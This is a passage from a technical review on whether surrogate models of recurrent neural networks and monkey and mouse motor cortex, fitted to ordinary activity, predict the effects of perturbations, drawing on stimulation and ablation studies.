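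The mechanism was stable across fits. Langdon and Engel trained 200 reference networks, fitted 100 small circuits to each, and kept the 10 per network that best reproduced held-out ordinary trials. Within a reference network, the connectivity of the best circuit had an average correlation of 0.98 with that of the other nine. Connectivity varied about four times as much across all the networks as between fits to the same one. The 200 solutions fell into three clusters, all of which used inhibition from the context nodes. Some of this stability comes from the design, since each input and output was tied to its own node. Langdon and Engel illustrate the perturbations with an example network and give no separate effect sizes for the other 199.

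Because the fit also rewards correct outputs, the circuit might have reflected the task instead of the network's own mechanism. A control analysis fitted circuits to activity shuffled between trial conditions, while keeping the correct relation between inputs and outputs. These circuits still performed the task, but their connectivity was less similar to the best original fit. The recorded activity had therefore constrained the connectivity. The comparison used the connectivity as a whole, so the circuits fitted to shuffled data may also have inhibited irrelevant signals.

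Inhibition may work similarly to LINT's gain mechanism. A rectified unit stops responding to small signals when inhibition pushes its input below zero, much as a hyperbolic-tangent unit does when a cue saturates it. In both cases, the context cue makes the units that carry the irrelevant signal less responsive.

Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to the monkey recordings that Valente and colleagues had used, and again found inhibition of irrelevant signals. The fitted dimensions contained only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's. They had no perturbation data, so they compared error trials with correct trials. If failed suppression causes errors, irrelevant signals should be stronger on error trials, and they were in both monkeys. This supports the account but doesn't show that failed suppression caused the errors, because whatever caused them could also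 have changed the activity.

### What a low-rank account leaves out

In both of these tasks, a network only has to choose between two answers, so it can tolerate considerable error in its internal state. It can tolerate less when it has to keep track of a position. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* studied position tracking with a 512-unit network that had to stop at an unmarked reward zone, and checked its main results on variants with other designs.

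A two-dimensional description of the network passed one causal test. At every time step, the researchers replaced activity along the two directions of greatest variance with its normal values at one place on the track. With values from the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. With values from places far from the zone, it never stopped. Setting the activity along these two directions therefore made the agent behave as if it were at the corresponding place.

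Other directions also mattered, even when they contributed little variance. The sixth direction accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but removing it cut rewards on trials without a location cue by 93%. The network needed 15 directions to reach over 99% of the rewards at the training speeds and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. A researcher who chose a surrogate's rank by R² could leave out the sixth direction, since this would lower R² by only about 0.04, and would then mispredict the effect of removing that direction from the network.

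Truncating the connectivity produced a similar pattern. When the researchers halved the speeds, networks truncated to 128 modes earned no rewards on uncued trials but still performed well when a cue marked the zone. At doubled speeds, heavily truncated networks seemed to do better than at the training speeds, but they consistently made their first stop too early. The reward score did not reflect this error, which is a reason to score the stopping position as well.

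To find out how the weaker modes help, the researchers rewrote the connectivity as connections between modes and deleted some of them. They tested the altered networks at half speed:

| Connections deleted | Effect on uncued rewards |
|---|---|
| Self-connection of mode 1 or mode 2 | Fell to 0% |
| Self-connection of one mode from the fourth onwards | No effect |
| Inputs from weaker modes to mode 1 or mode 2 | Fell rapidly to 0% as more were deleted |
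| Inputs to the weaker modes | Remained above 99% |

The two leading modes maintain the estimate of location, and many small inputs from the other modes correct it. A surrogate with only the leading modes would predict the first two rows but not the third. The same division appeared in a two-dimensional maze. A network with 64 modes earned as many rewards as the original, but its estimate of location was worse and it took less efficient routes. After a change of speed, the error in the leading mode stayed below 0.2 activity units in the full network but exceeded 1.0 when only two modes remained.

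The activity was also a poor guide to which units affected the stopping point. The researchers silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. Units with similar contributions to the main directions of activity often had very different effects. Rescaling the output of fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by their measured effects, shifted the stopping point predictably, but larger groups were needed when units were chosen by their contribution to the activity. In a low-rank network, a unit's entry in m corresponds to its contribution to the activity, and its entry in n to the effect of its output. The measured shifts would make a good test set for a surrogate fitted only to ordinary trials.

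### How many modes a network really needs

The large mode counts depend partly on the method used to reduce the matrix. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues compared two ways of reducing 100-unit networks trained without a rank constraint. One was ordinary truncation, and the other was to keep the directions whose removal most changes the activity at the next time step.

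Removing a direction a of length 1 replaces W with W − a(aᵀW). The recurrent input Wr, where r is the vector of firing rates, then loses its component along a. The change is largest when a points along Wr. The method measures this change at many states that the network visits during the task to find the directions in which recurrent input pushes the activity. A second version does the same for the directions from which the connections read.

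| Task | Modes kept by strength | Directions of recurrent input | Directions read by the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Generating sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

These are the numbers needed to keep the error within four times that of the full network. The first column comes from one example network per task, and the other two are averages over 20 networks. Adding modes back could also make performance worse. In one integration network, going from 60 to 61 modes slightly changed the recurrent activity near the start of the trial, which caused the network to make the same choice on trials with opposite correct answers.

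Truncation may therefore greatly overstate the rank that a surrogate fitted to the track network's activity would need. But when Krause and colleagues measured the directions at random states instead of states from the task, the reduced networks performed much worse for the same number of dimensions. Which connections matter depends on which states the network visits, so a reduction that suits ordinary trials may omit connections that become important when a perturbation pushes the network to an unusual state.

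The risk is lowest for perturbations along the main directions of activity when the outcome is a simple choice. It is higher when the prediction concerns recovery from a push, small errors in a continuous quantity, or inputs outside the training range.

### Gated and state-space models

All of these tests used simple rate networks, and there is very little comparable evidence for other recurrent architectures. There appear to be no published perturbation tests of low-rank surrogates fitted to gated networks or state-space models. Valente and colleagues named gated networks as a direction for future work in 2022.

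Gated networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), learn gates that control how much of its previous state each unit keeps. If a gate replaces 10% of a unit's state at each step, a push to that unit fades over about 10 steps, compared with about 100 steps if the gate replaces only 1%. The standard surrogate has one fixed time constant, so it would have to imitate these changes in timescale with its recurrent connections. It also has no separate variable for a gate, so it is unclear how to reproduce a perturbation that forces a gate open or shut.

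The nearest evidence comes from *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which tested whether GRUs and LSTMs use variables from a simple symbolic algorithm, such as a count. The method, distributed alignment search, assumes that some rotation Q of the hidden state h puts each variable in its own set of coordinates. It then transfers the variable from a source run to a target run:

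$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((1-D)\,Qh^{\text{target}} + D\,Qh^{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix D selects the coordinates that hold the variable. If the source run has counted to five and the target run to three, the target network should continue after the swap as though it had counted to five. The score is the share of trials on which the network behaves as the algorithm predicts. This is a direct causal test, but the algorithm has no connectivity, so it cannot predict the effect of silencing a particular unit. Q is also fitted using swaps of this kind, so the evaluation is closer to a new-pattern test than to an unperturbed-only test.

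State-space models carry information through a sequence in a hidden state of fixed size. In Mamba, a state-space model widely used for language, the rule that updates this state depends on the current input. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) noted that researchers had not systematically applied circuit-level analysis to such models, and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that mechanistic interpretability still focused mainly on transformers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) intervened on groups of directions inside Mamba and improved its performance. The improvement shows that these directions influence the output, but the paper did not use a fitted low-rank surrogate to predict the effect.

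In Mamba, part of the prediction would not need a surrogate. For a fixed sequence of inputs, the state of one layer follows h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t, so a perturbation δ added to the state just before step 1 becomes A_t…A_2A_1δ by step t. Prediction gets harder when the altered state changes the layer's output, because later layers then receive different inputs and update their states with different A_t and B_t. If the model is generating text, it may also choose a different next word, which changes the input to every layer from then on.

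## Testing surrogates of monkey motor cortex

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) tested surrogates of monkey motor cortex by stimulating the cortex while the animals reached for targets. They used light in two monkeys and electric current in two others. They then compared the predictions of several models, some of which they had fitted only to trials without stimulation, with how quickly activity recovered.

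### Three explanations for low-dimensional activity

During simple reaches, motor cortex activity varies in only a few dimensions. O'Shea and colleagues consider three explanations for this, which differ in what should happen after a perturbation:

| Explanation | How the circuit works | After a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional reservoir | The circuit can generate many slow patterns, and a simple reach uses a few of them | Nearly any push causes a complex, long-lasting response |
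| Low-dimensional subspace | Only activity in a few directions shapes later task activity | A push has lasting effects only if it reaches those directions |
| Externally imposed path | Inputs from other brain areas keep activity on a set course | Every push fades quickly |

The subspace explanation is the closest to a low-rank network, in which activity influences the rest of the network only through the n vectors.

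### Stimulation with light

O'Shea and colleagues used a virus to make excitatory neurons across the arm area of the motor cortex sensitive to light. On each trial, the monkey touched a central target, saw one of four reach targets, and moved after a cue. On 40–45% of trials, chosen at random, the researchers shone continuous light on the neurons for 200 milliseconds at one of five moments, from before the target appeared to just after the hand began to move. At each of four stimulation sites, they recorded 205 to 246 neurons, a few at a time over many sessions, and combined their trial averages.

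The light changed firing rates up to about 2 millimetres away. O'Shea and colleagues found that it displaced the population's state by more than the largest distance between any two states reached on unstimulated trials, but this displacement faded rapidly once the light went off. The monkeys' hands followed their usual paths. Light in the premotor cortex at the moment of the cue delayed the reach by at most about 13 milliseconds on average.

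The light also displaced activity partly along directions that the circuit uses. The researchers defined the task activity space as the 16 to 18 dimensions containing 95% of the explainable variance in unstimulated trial averages. The light pushed activity further into this space than a randomly oriented push of the same size would have.

The shift was almost the same for every reach direction and timing. A statistical model that kept the underlying reach-related activity identical with and without light fitted the recordings about as well as one that allowed it to change. Each site therefore provided 20 combinations of direction and timing but essentially one perturbation pattern.

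The rapid decay is evidence against the reservoir explanation. O'Shea and colleagues simulated a reservoir network of 800 units, in which random pushes to excitatory units caused long-lasting responses. But, following earlier work, they gave each unit a time constant of 200 milliseconds, so the response to a push would fade slowly even without any connections. The rapid decay is therefore stronger evidence against this network than against high-dimensional circuits in general.

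### A linear surrogate that recovered too slowly

The simplest surrogate in the study was a latent linear dynamical system, which O'Shea and colleagues fitted to unstimulated trial averages. To test it, they converted the firing rates measured at the end of the light pulse into values of the hidden variables and ran the model forward. Because they started from the measured state, they didn't need to know how strongly the light drove each neuron. But this also meant the test covered only the model's prediction of the recovery after the pulse, not the response during it.

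The model wrongly predicted a slow decay. All its modes were slow because the reach-related activity it reproduced was slow, and the displacement had a large component along the directions in which that activity varied. Unrecorded neurons may also have contributed, because they can lengthen a surrogate's time constants.

Refitting the model to both stimulated and unstimulated trials fixed the mismatch. The new model had a pair of modes that decayed quickly, and its connectivity was non-normal. Slow modes drove the fast ones but the fast modes had little effect on them, so activity along the fast modes could vary a great deal during a reach and still disappear soon after stimulation. The agreement doesn't show that the model can predict responses to new stimulation, because the fitting data included all the stimulated conditions.

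To test whether the refitted model generalized, the researchers shuffled the end-of-pulse changes in firing rate across neurons, as if the virus had made different neurons sensitive to light. The model again predicted a slow decay. It had apparently learned to suppress one pattern, while most other patterns still excited its slow modes.

Nobody delivered the shuffled stimulus to a monkey, so calling this a failure assumes that the cortex would also recover quickly from it. That is reasonable, because all four sites recovered quickly even though the affected neurons differed. A direct test would have required delivering several patterns at the same site and holding some of them out.

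### Task activity space and task dynamics space

O'Shea and colleagues distinguish the task activity space, where activity varies during the task, from the task dynamics space, where a change in activity affects what happens later. Researchers often assume that the two are the same.

A small example shows how they can differ. Suppose pattern p keeps 95% of its activity from one time step to the next and drives a perpendicular pattern q with weight 2. Pattern q keeps 20% of its own activity and has no influence on p. Once the ratio between them settles, q is about 2.7 times as large as p and accounts for 88% of the variance, so an analysis that ranks directions by variance would put q first. Yet three steps after a push to q, less than 1% of the push remains. After a push to p, 86% remains, and the push also changes q.

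A linear system with one hidden variable would fit this circuit's ordinary activity perfectly. But it would represent a push to q as a change in its slow variable, so it would predict a slow recovery. The motor cortex surrogate failed in much the same way.

In a low-rank network, the span of the n vectors corresponds to the task dynamics space. If a researcher fitted a low-rank surrogate to these trial averages with a penalty on large weights, the n vectors would tend to lie within the task activity space. The light strongly affected that space, so the surrogate would probably also recover too slowly. O'Shea and colleagues did not fit such a surrogate.

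### A network of excitatory and inhibitory units

The main surrogate was a linear network of 1,500 to 2,500 units with two biological constraints. Each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them (Dale's law), and the excitatory and inhibitory weights onto each unit were balanced. A quarter of the possible connections were present. The units did not correspond to particular recorded neurons.

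Before fitting, the researchers chose a random subspace with K = N/100 dimensions, or 15 to 25, to be the task dynamics space. They then required it to be self-contained, which means that activity outside the subspace cannot influence later activity inside it. Let the K rows of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The network and the constraint are

$$x_{t+1} = Wx_t + u_t, \qquad UW(\mathbb{1}-U^{\top}U)=0$$

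where x is the activity of all units, W the connectivity and u the external input. The matrix 𝟙 − UᵀU removes the part of x that lies inside the subspace, so the constraint sets the effect of everything else to zero. The activity inside the subspace, z = Ux, then follows an equation of its own:

$$z_{t+1} = (UWU^{\top})\,z_t + Uu_t$$

This network is not strictly low-rank, because activity outside the subspace has its own random recurrent connections. But a linear low-rank network meets the same condition. With W = mnᵀ/N, the projection n·x becomes (n·m/N)(n·x) at the next step, apart from any input, so activity perpendicular to n cannot affect it.

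O'Shea and colleagues fitted the large network only to unstimulated trials and reconstructed the recordings only from activity inside the subspace. For these trials, the network is therefore equivalent to a linear dynamical system with K hidden variables, and it explained about as much of the held-out unstimulated activity as the ordinary linear system did. The important difference was how the stimulus entered each model. The ordinary system started from a state inferred from the measured firing rates, whereas in the large network the researchers added a constant input to a random 75% of the excitatory units, with a strength that varied from unit to unit.

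The networks' responses resembled the monkeys'. In simulations of 20 networks, each given 100 random stimulation patterns, stimulation moved activity a long way, and the resulting activity overlapped the task activity space more than chance would predict. The effect faded rapidly after the input stopped and had little influence on what followed. In an example network, one activity pattern accounted for 98% of the variance in the effect, compared with 73% for the leading pattern in recordings from one site, although those recordings also contained noise.

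### Why the effect fades in the model

The response has a large part that balance cancels and a small part that reaches the task dynamics space. Two units are enough to illustrate the cancellation, one standing for all the excitatory neurons and the other for all the inhibitory ones:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\5&-5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

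A pulse to the excitatory unit strongly excites both units. At the next step, equal excitation and inhibition cancel. Larger networks behave similarly. O'Shea and colleagues show that Dale's law makes the most amplified input a contrast between excitatory and inhibitory units, and that the output is joint activity in both. Under the usual scaling of connection strengths, this amplification grows in proportion to √N.

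The same mechanism explains the overlap with the task activity space. Ordinary inputs and noise also drive the two cell types somewhat differently, and the network amplifies this difference into joint activity. That pattern becomes a prominent direction of variance during reaching, although it has almost no lasting influence. Light aimed at excitatory neurons produces much the same pattern.

The remaining part of the stimulus points in an effectively random direction. If a random vector has length 1, its squared length is shared on average equally among N perpendicular directions, and K of them receive K/N. The typical length of its projection into the task dynamics space is therefore

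$$\sqrt{K/N}=\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$$

Only about 1% of the squared length of the push reaches directions with slow dynamics.

The value of 0.1 comes from choosing K = N/100, not from a measurement. With the same 20 slow dimensions, the projection would be 0.32 in a network of 200 units and 0.004 in a circuit of a million neurons. The real cortex has far more neurons than the model, which favours the explanation if K stays small and the light has no special alignment with the task dynamics space.

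K may depend on the task. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded from the primary motor cortex of monkeys during a demanding force-tracking task. The monkeys controlled only one external quantity, but their cortical activity had many more dimensions than researchers had traditionally assumed, and it moved flexibly among them. A surrogate fitted to simple reaches may therefore miss directions that matter in other movements. O'Shea and colleagues suggest that the cortex could maintain separate self-contained subspaces for different tasks.

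The fast decay outside the subspace also came from an assumption. The fit to ordinary trials depends only on activity inside the subspace, so it does not determine how quickly other activity fades. The researchers started from random connections whose largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.85, and fitting left the connections outside the subspace largely unchanged. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, a mode with an eigenvalue of that magnitude has a time constant of about 60 milliseconds. If those connections had included modes with eigenvalues of 0.99, the network could have fitted the same reaches equally well, but part of the effect would have lasted for about a second.

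The 20 fitted networks all started with the same kind of fast-decaying connectivity, so their agreement doesn't show that ordinary activity determined the response. The successful prediction does support the model's assumptions, which are physiologically reasonable and could have turned out to be wrong.

### What the model predicted without stimulation data

Some of the reported agreement needed stimulation data and some did not:

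| Result | Stimulation data used |
|---|---|
| Activity recovers quickly after the light | None that could affect the speed of recovery |
| The effect overlaps the task activity space more than chance | None that could affect the direction of the effect |
| The model reproduces the recorded neurons' time courses | The other stimulated conditions, to fit the readout |

For the first two results, the researchers adjusted the strength of the simulated stimulus to match the measured displacement. In a linear network, this changes the size of the effect but not its direction or speed of decay, so both results are still predictions from a model fitted without stimulation. They concern general features of the response, not which recorded neurons fire more or less.

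The third result needed a new readout because the original used only activity inside the task dynamics space, where the light had almost no effect. For each recorded neuron, O'Shea and colleagues fitted regression weights on 5K (75 to 125) randomly chosen network units. They used unstimulated trials and all but one of the stimulated conditions for the fit, then scored the prediction for the condition left out. Each condition combined one reach direction with one light timing, although one caption describes leaving out an entire timing.

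The held-out data were easy to predict because the light had nearly the same effect in every condition. A researcher could average the effect over the other conditions and add it to the unstimulated activity, without using a network. O'Shea and colleagues do not report this baseline. The reconstruction shows that the network's time courses are rich enough to describe the recordings, but it provides little further evidence that the connectivity is right.

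The study therefore includes a successful unperturbed-only test of recovery speed but does not meet the criteria for a predictive or mechanistic pass. It reports no score for the indirect responses of particular neurons. The light also acted on many neurons around the fibre, and the recordings do not distinguish cells that responded to it directly from cells excited by other cells.

### Electrical stimulation

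Fast recovery from light is consistent with both the subspace and the external-path explanations. To distinguish them, O'Shea and colleagues needed a perturbation that reached the task dynamics space. They reasoned that a perturbation that altered movement would probably reach it. They stimulated two other monkeys with trains of current pulses at 333 pulses per second, usually for 200 milliseconds, and recorded nearby neurons simultaneously with a dense electrode probe.

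The current produced large electrical artefacts that hid the neurons' spikes. The researchers removed them with an algorithm that relies on the artefacts spreading broadly along the probe. They checked the procedure by adding real artefacts to unstimulated recordings and recovering the known spikes. In 15 of the 21 sessions, the amplifier saturated briefly during pulses, so they also corrected for missed spikes. They applied the same processing to the unstimulated data they used for comparison.

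In some sessions, mainly those in the primary motor cortex, current delivered during a reach deflected the hand. The neural response included a shift common to all conditions, as it had with light. In many sessions, the states for different reaches also moved closer together. If c is the point towards which they converge, a simplified description is

$$z_{\text{stim}} = c+\beta(z-c)$$

With β = 0.7, two states that are normally 10 units apart end up 7 apart. The contraction was strongest during stimulation and lasted for hundreds of milliseconds afterwards.

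Sessions with more contraction also had larger changes in hand velocity. Across 12 sessions in the primary motor cortex, 11 electrical and one optical, the contraction accounted for 63% of the variance in the behavioural effect, while the size of the overall displacement accounted for only 5%. The relation in the premotor cortex was weaker and not statistically significant. The current and electrode position varied between sessions, so stronger stimulation might have independently caused both the contraction and the movement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any large displacement of motor cortex activity should affect behaviour.

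The researchers then tested whether the dynamics fitted to unstimulated trials could predict the recovery. They estimated the shift common to all conditions, again using a readout fitted to the other stimulated conditions, and subtracted it. They projected what remained at the end of the pulse into the task dynamics space and ran the fitted dynamics forward for 200 milliseconds. In most datasets, the prediction correlated strongly with the measured recovery. It did better than a control that kept the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues but paired them differently, so slow decay alone did not explain the match. In several datasets from one monkey, noise severely limited the correlation any model could reach.

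This test favoured the surrogate in several ways. The prediction started from a measured state, the score covered only activity inside the task dynamics space, and a correlation is unaffected by errors in the overall size of the effect. The perturbation also lay in familiar directions, since with β = 0.7 its effect is −0.3 times the usual difference between a reach and the point of convergence. In a linear network, such an effect evolves much like ordinary differences between reaches, apart from the influence of target-specific inputs. Carrying those differences forward at −0.3 times their usual size would have been a useful baseline.

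The researchers also let the model infer the starting state, instead of projecting the measured state, and combined its prediction with the estimated common shift. This explained a large share of the variance in stimulated activity, but the additional freedom makes it a weaker test than the correlation.

The electrical experiment adds evidence that some perturbations have lasting, structured effects, which would not occur if activity followed a rigid, externally imposed path. Within the task dynamics space, the large network is a linear system fitted to ordinary trials, and its slow dynamics predicted the recovery reasonably well. The linear surrogate therefore probably failed with light because the whole measured displacement was treated as though it lay in that space.

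### Recovery driven by other areas

A perturbation can fade because the recorded circuit is insensitive to it, or because another part of the brain corrects it. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) reports clear evidence of such correction in mice. In the task, a mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, then licked left or right after a 1.3-second delay (*Left or Right?*, Neuroscience News). Activity in the premotor cortex during the delay predicted which way the mouse would lick.

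Li and colleagues used light to silence much of the premotor cortex on one side during the delay. Activity specific to the planned movement quickly returned once the silencing ended. It did not return after they silenced both sides, which indicates that the intact hemisphere had restored the other. When they cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain its preparatory activity. Each hemisphere could therefore maintain the plan on its own and also receive corrections from the other.

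A surrogate of one hemisphere can easily get this wrong. Suppose the left hemisphere follows

$$\tau\frac{dx_L}{dt}=-x_L+1.5\tanh(x_L)+0.5\tanh(x_R)$$

and the right follows the same equation with L and R exchanged. Both settle near 1.9 for one plan and −1.9 for the other. Without the connection between them, each would still have stable states near 1.3 and −1.3. If a perturbation resets only the left side to zero, the right side drives it back to the correct state. If it resets both, only noise can determine where they go.

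On ordinary trials x_L and x_R are equal, so a surrogate of the left hemisphere alone could fit the data perfectly with 2 tanh(x_L). Resetting x_L to zero removes all of this surrogate's information about the original plan. It would correctly predict that the plan is lost after two-sided silencing, but wrongly predict the same after one-sided silencing.

In the monkey experiments too, the fast recovery from light might partly reflect correction from outside the stimulated cortex, as well as the light's failure to reach the task dynamics space. O'Shea and colleagues stimulated only the left hemisphere, and they acknowledge that the dynamics they measured probably reflect the combined activity of the motor cortex and the thalamus, a deeper structure with strong connections in both directions. However, light left the underlying reach-related activity almost unchanged even during the pulse. This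 favours the explanation that the light failed to reach the task dynamics space, because a correction would normally follow an error.

The lasting effects of electrical stimulation do not show that the relevant dynamics are local either. Current excites axons, possibly including those that connect the cortex and thalamus, so it may change the input the cortex receives after the pulse. The electrical results are evidence against a path that outside areas impose regardless of what happens in the cortex, but they are compatible with a loop through several areas.

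How much outside input corrects a perturbation may also depend on what the animal is doing. Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation in macaque motor cortex*, electrically stimulated the motor cortex while monkeys prepared to reach for a stationary or moving target. Stimulation delayed reaches to the stationary target but not to the moving one, and neural activity recovered faster when the target moved. In a network model, continuous feedback about the moving target quickly corrected the disturbance. A surrogate fitted only to stationary-target trials and lacking this feedback would tend to predict too slow a recovery when the target moved, even if its recurrent connections were correct.

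## Comparing rival models on the same perturbations

When a surrogate mispredicts the effect of a perturbation, it is often unclear which of its assumptions caused the error. Researchers can narrow this down by fitting several models that differ in a single assumption and testing them all on the same perturbations. Sourmpis and colleagues did this with two simulated circuits and with data from mice. None of their models was low-rank, but the comparison still matters for low-rank surrogates because the researchers scored each type of model on both ordinary and perturbed activity, and the type with the best fit to ordinary activity predicted perturbed activity poorly.

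### Two circuits that look alike

Each simulated circuit has two areas, A and B, with 250 spiking neurons per area, 80% of them excitatory. In the feedforward circuit, A projects to B but B does not project to A. In the recurrent circuit, each area projects to the other. In both circuits, a stimulus evokes a brief burst of activity on about half of the trials, first in A and about 8 milliseconds later in B. On the remaining trials, both areas stay at their baseline rates. Sourmpis and colleagues trained the two circuits towards the same target activity, and their trial averages differed by at most about half a spike per second.

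They silenced B by injecting current into its inhibitory neurons for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus, and activated it by injecting current into its excitatory neurons. They counted a trial as a hit if the average rate in A exceeded 8 spikes per second, so nothing done to B in the feedforward circuit can affect the hit rate. In the recurrent circuit, silencing B lowered the hit rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with a fall from 50% to 29% in the idealised two-area example.

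They recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit, used half for fitting, and compared two main models. The generic network has units with smooth firing rates, and any unit can excite or inhibit any other. The constrained network, which they call a bioRNN, has spiking units and follows three rules about wiring:

- All the outgoing connections of a unit have the same sign, set by its cell type (Dale's law).
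- Inhibitory units connect only to units in their own area.
- A penalty on connections between areas keeps them sparse.

Both models had one unit per neuron and used the same training data, loss functions and number of training steps. Both allowed connections from B to A at the start of training, so whether those connections remained depended on the fit.

### Better fits and worse predictions

Sourmpis and colleagues scored activity in A by the distance between matched pairs of simulated and reference trials, where lower is better. On ordinary test trials from the feedforward circuit, the generic network scored 0.16 and the constrained network 0.19. With light on B, the distance rose to 1.15 for the generic network but only to 0.25 for the constrained one. The ranking also reversed in the recurrent circuit. The intervals were wide for each circuit alone, but the difference was clear when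 the researchers combined the two circuits (p = 0.0003).

When Sourmpis and colleagues silenced B in the generic network, every trial became a hit, although the true effect was close to zero. The error in the predicted change in hit rate, averaged over silencing and activation in both circuits, was 48.5 percentage points for the generic network and 7 for the constrained one.

Predicting no change would have been much more accurate than the generic network. This baseline is exactly right for both perturbations of the feedforward circuit and wrong by 3 points for silencing in the recurrent circuit. If activating B in the recurrent circuit changes the hit rate by x points, the baseline's average error across the four cases is (3 + x)/4. The hit rate starts near 50%, so x cannot be much more than 50, and the average error cannot be much more than 13 points.

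It is less clear that the constrained network beats this baseline, since it does so only if x is above 25. It probably does not on the feedforward circuit, where light on B leaves activity in A unchanged. The generic network's unperturbed output should therefore score about 0.16 on the perturbed trials, compared with 0.25 for the constrained network's actual prediction. The feedforward circuit tests whether a model predicts an effect where there is none, and a model can pass that test without capturing any real influence of one area on another.

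The simulated test also favours the constrained network because Sourmpis and colleagues built the reference circuits with the same kind of spiking neuron and the same rules about signs and local inhibition. They also copied the neurons' thresholds and noise levels from the reference circuits into the fitted networks. The simulations therefore show that correct constraints help, but real data are needed to test whether these constraints are correct enough for a brain.

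### Removing one constraint at a time

To find out which features mattered, Sourmpis and colleagues removed them from the constrained network one by one and refitted it. The table gives the distance in each condition, with 95% confidence intervals for the perturbed trials. The intervals for ordinary trials were ±0.03 or less.

| Model | Feedforward, ordinary | Feedforward, perturbed | Recurrent, ordinary | Recurrent, perturbed |
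|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained network | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Without the single-trial loss | 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.44 ± 0.09 |
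| Generic network | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |

Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most. Removing either one barely changed the fit to ordinary trials but made the predictions for perturbed trials much worse in both circuits.

Spikes made no significant difference. The first version of the paper by Sourmpis and colleagues described an advantage for spiking, but an eLife referee objected that no figure supported it. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that the improvement was not significant and reworded the claim. They suggest that spikes may matter more for perturbations that depend on precise timing, since the ones they tested were broad in both space and time.

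The sparsity penalty had no significant effect overall, but its effect seems to depend on the circuit. The penalty pushes weak connections from B to A towards zero, which is right for the feedforward circuit and wrong for the recurrent one. Without it, the average distance on perturbed trials rose to 1.37 in the feedforward circuit and fell to 0.19 in the recurrent one. The feedforward average has an interval of ±1.42, which extends below zero although a distance cannot be negative, so a few very bad fits probably account for much of the increase. With so few fits, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that sparsity is unimportant.

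Across the seven models, the fit to ordinary trials was a poor predictor of the score on perturbed ones. The rank correlation was 0.02 for the feedforward circuit and −0.63 for the recurrent one, and neither differs reliably from zero with so few models. On the feedforward circuit, the version without spikes did better than the full constrained network on both ordinary and perturbed trials, so a good fit does not itself cause bad predictions.

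### Why cell-type constraints help

Sourmpis and colleagues attribute the result to the first step of the response. In the constrained network, the immediate effect of driving a cell always has the right sign and stays in the right area, which is often not the case in the other models.

A small example shows why ordinary activity does not settle this. Suppose B contains one excitatory and one inhibitory unit that always fire at the same rate r. If their connections to A have weights w_E and w_I, then A receives

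$$w_E\,r + w_I\,r = (w_E+w_I)\,r$$

In the feedforward circuit both weights are zero, but any pair of weights that adds up to zero fits ordinary activity equally well. A generic network might end up with w_E = −2 and w_I = 2. In that network, silencing B by driving its inhibitory unit up by 5 would excite A by 10.

Dale's law rules out that solution because w_E cannot be negative and w_I cannot be positive. It still allows w_E = 2 and w_I = −2, where driving the inhibitory unit suppresses A by 10. Sourmpis and colleagues saw this kind of error when they removed local inhibition and found that silencing B lowered the baseline activity in A. Requiring inhibition to stay local sets w_I to zero, and w_E must then also be zero to match ordinary activity.

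Local inhibition is not enough without Dale's law, because the inhibitory units in B might excite their neighbours. The current that should silence B could then activate it, and any real connection from B to A would carry the error to A. This may be why removing Dale's law did the most damage in the recurrent circuit.

In a low-rank surrogate, these constraints would restrict the part of n that ordinary activity leaves free. They help most when the perturbation acts on the property they describe. For example, light that drives inhibitory cells separates the activity of two cell types that usually fire together, so the prediction depends heavily on the signs of their connections. The constraints must also hold in the reference system. Units in an ordinary trained network usually have outgoing weights of both signs, so imposing Dale's law on a surrogate of such a network would probably make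 its predictions worse.

### Inactivation in mice

To test on real data, Sourmpis and colleagues used recordings from mice that had learned to lick after a whisker touch. Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*. On half of the trials, a device moved one whisker for 10 milliseconds. The mouse then had to wait one second for a tone before licking for water. Trained mice licked on 67% of trials with a whisker touch and about 20% of trials without one.

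Esmaeili and colleagues used light to silence one cortical area at a time in nine mice. Sourmpis and colleagues modelled six of these areas and three periods (around the touch, during the delay, and after the tone), which gave 18 combinations of area and period. They fitted the models only to trials without light.

The ranking of the two main models reversed again. On ordinary trials, the generic network's distance was 0.62 and the constrained network's was 0.76, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In predicting how light changed lick probability, the generic network was off by an average of 21 percentage points and the constrained network by 16 (p = 0.014). As in the simulations, Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement.

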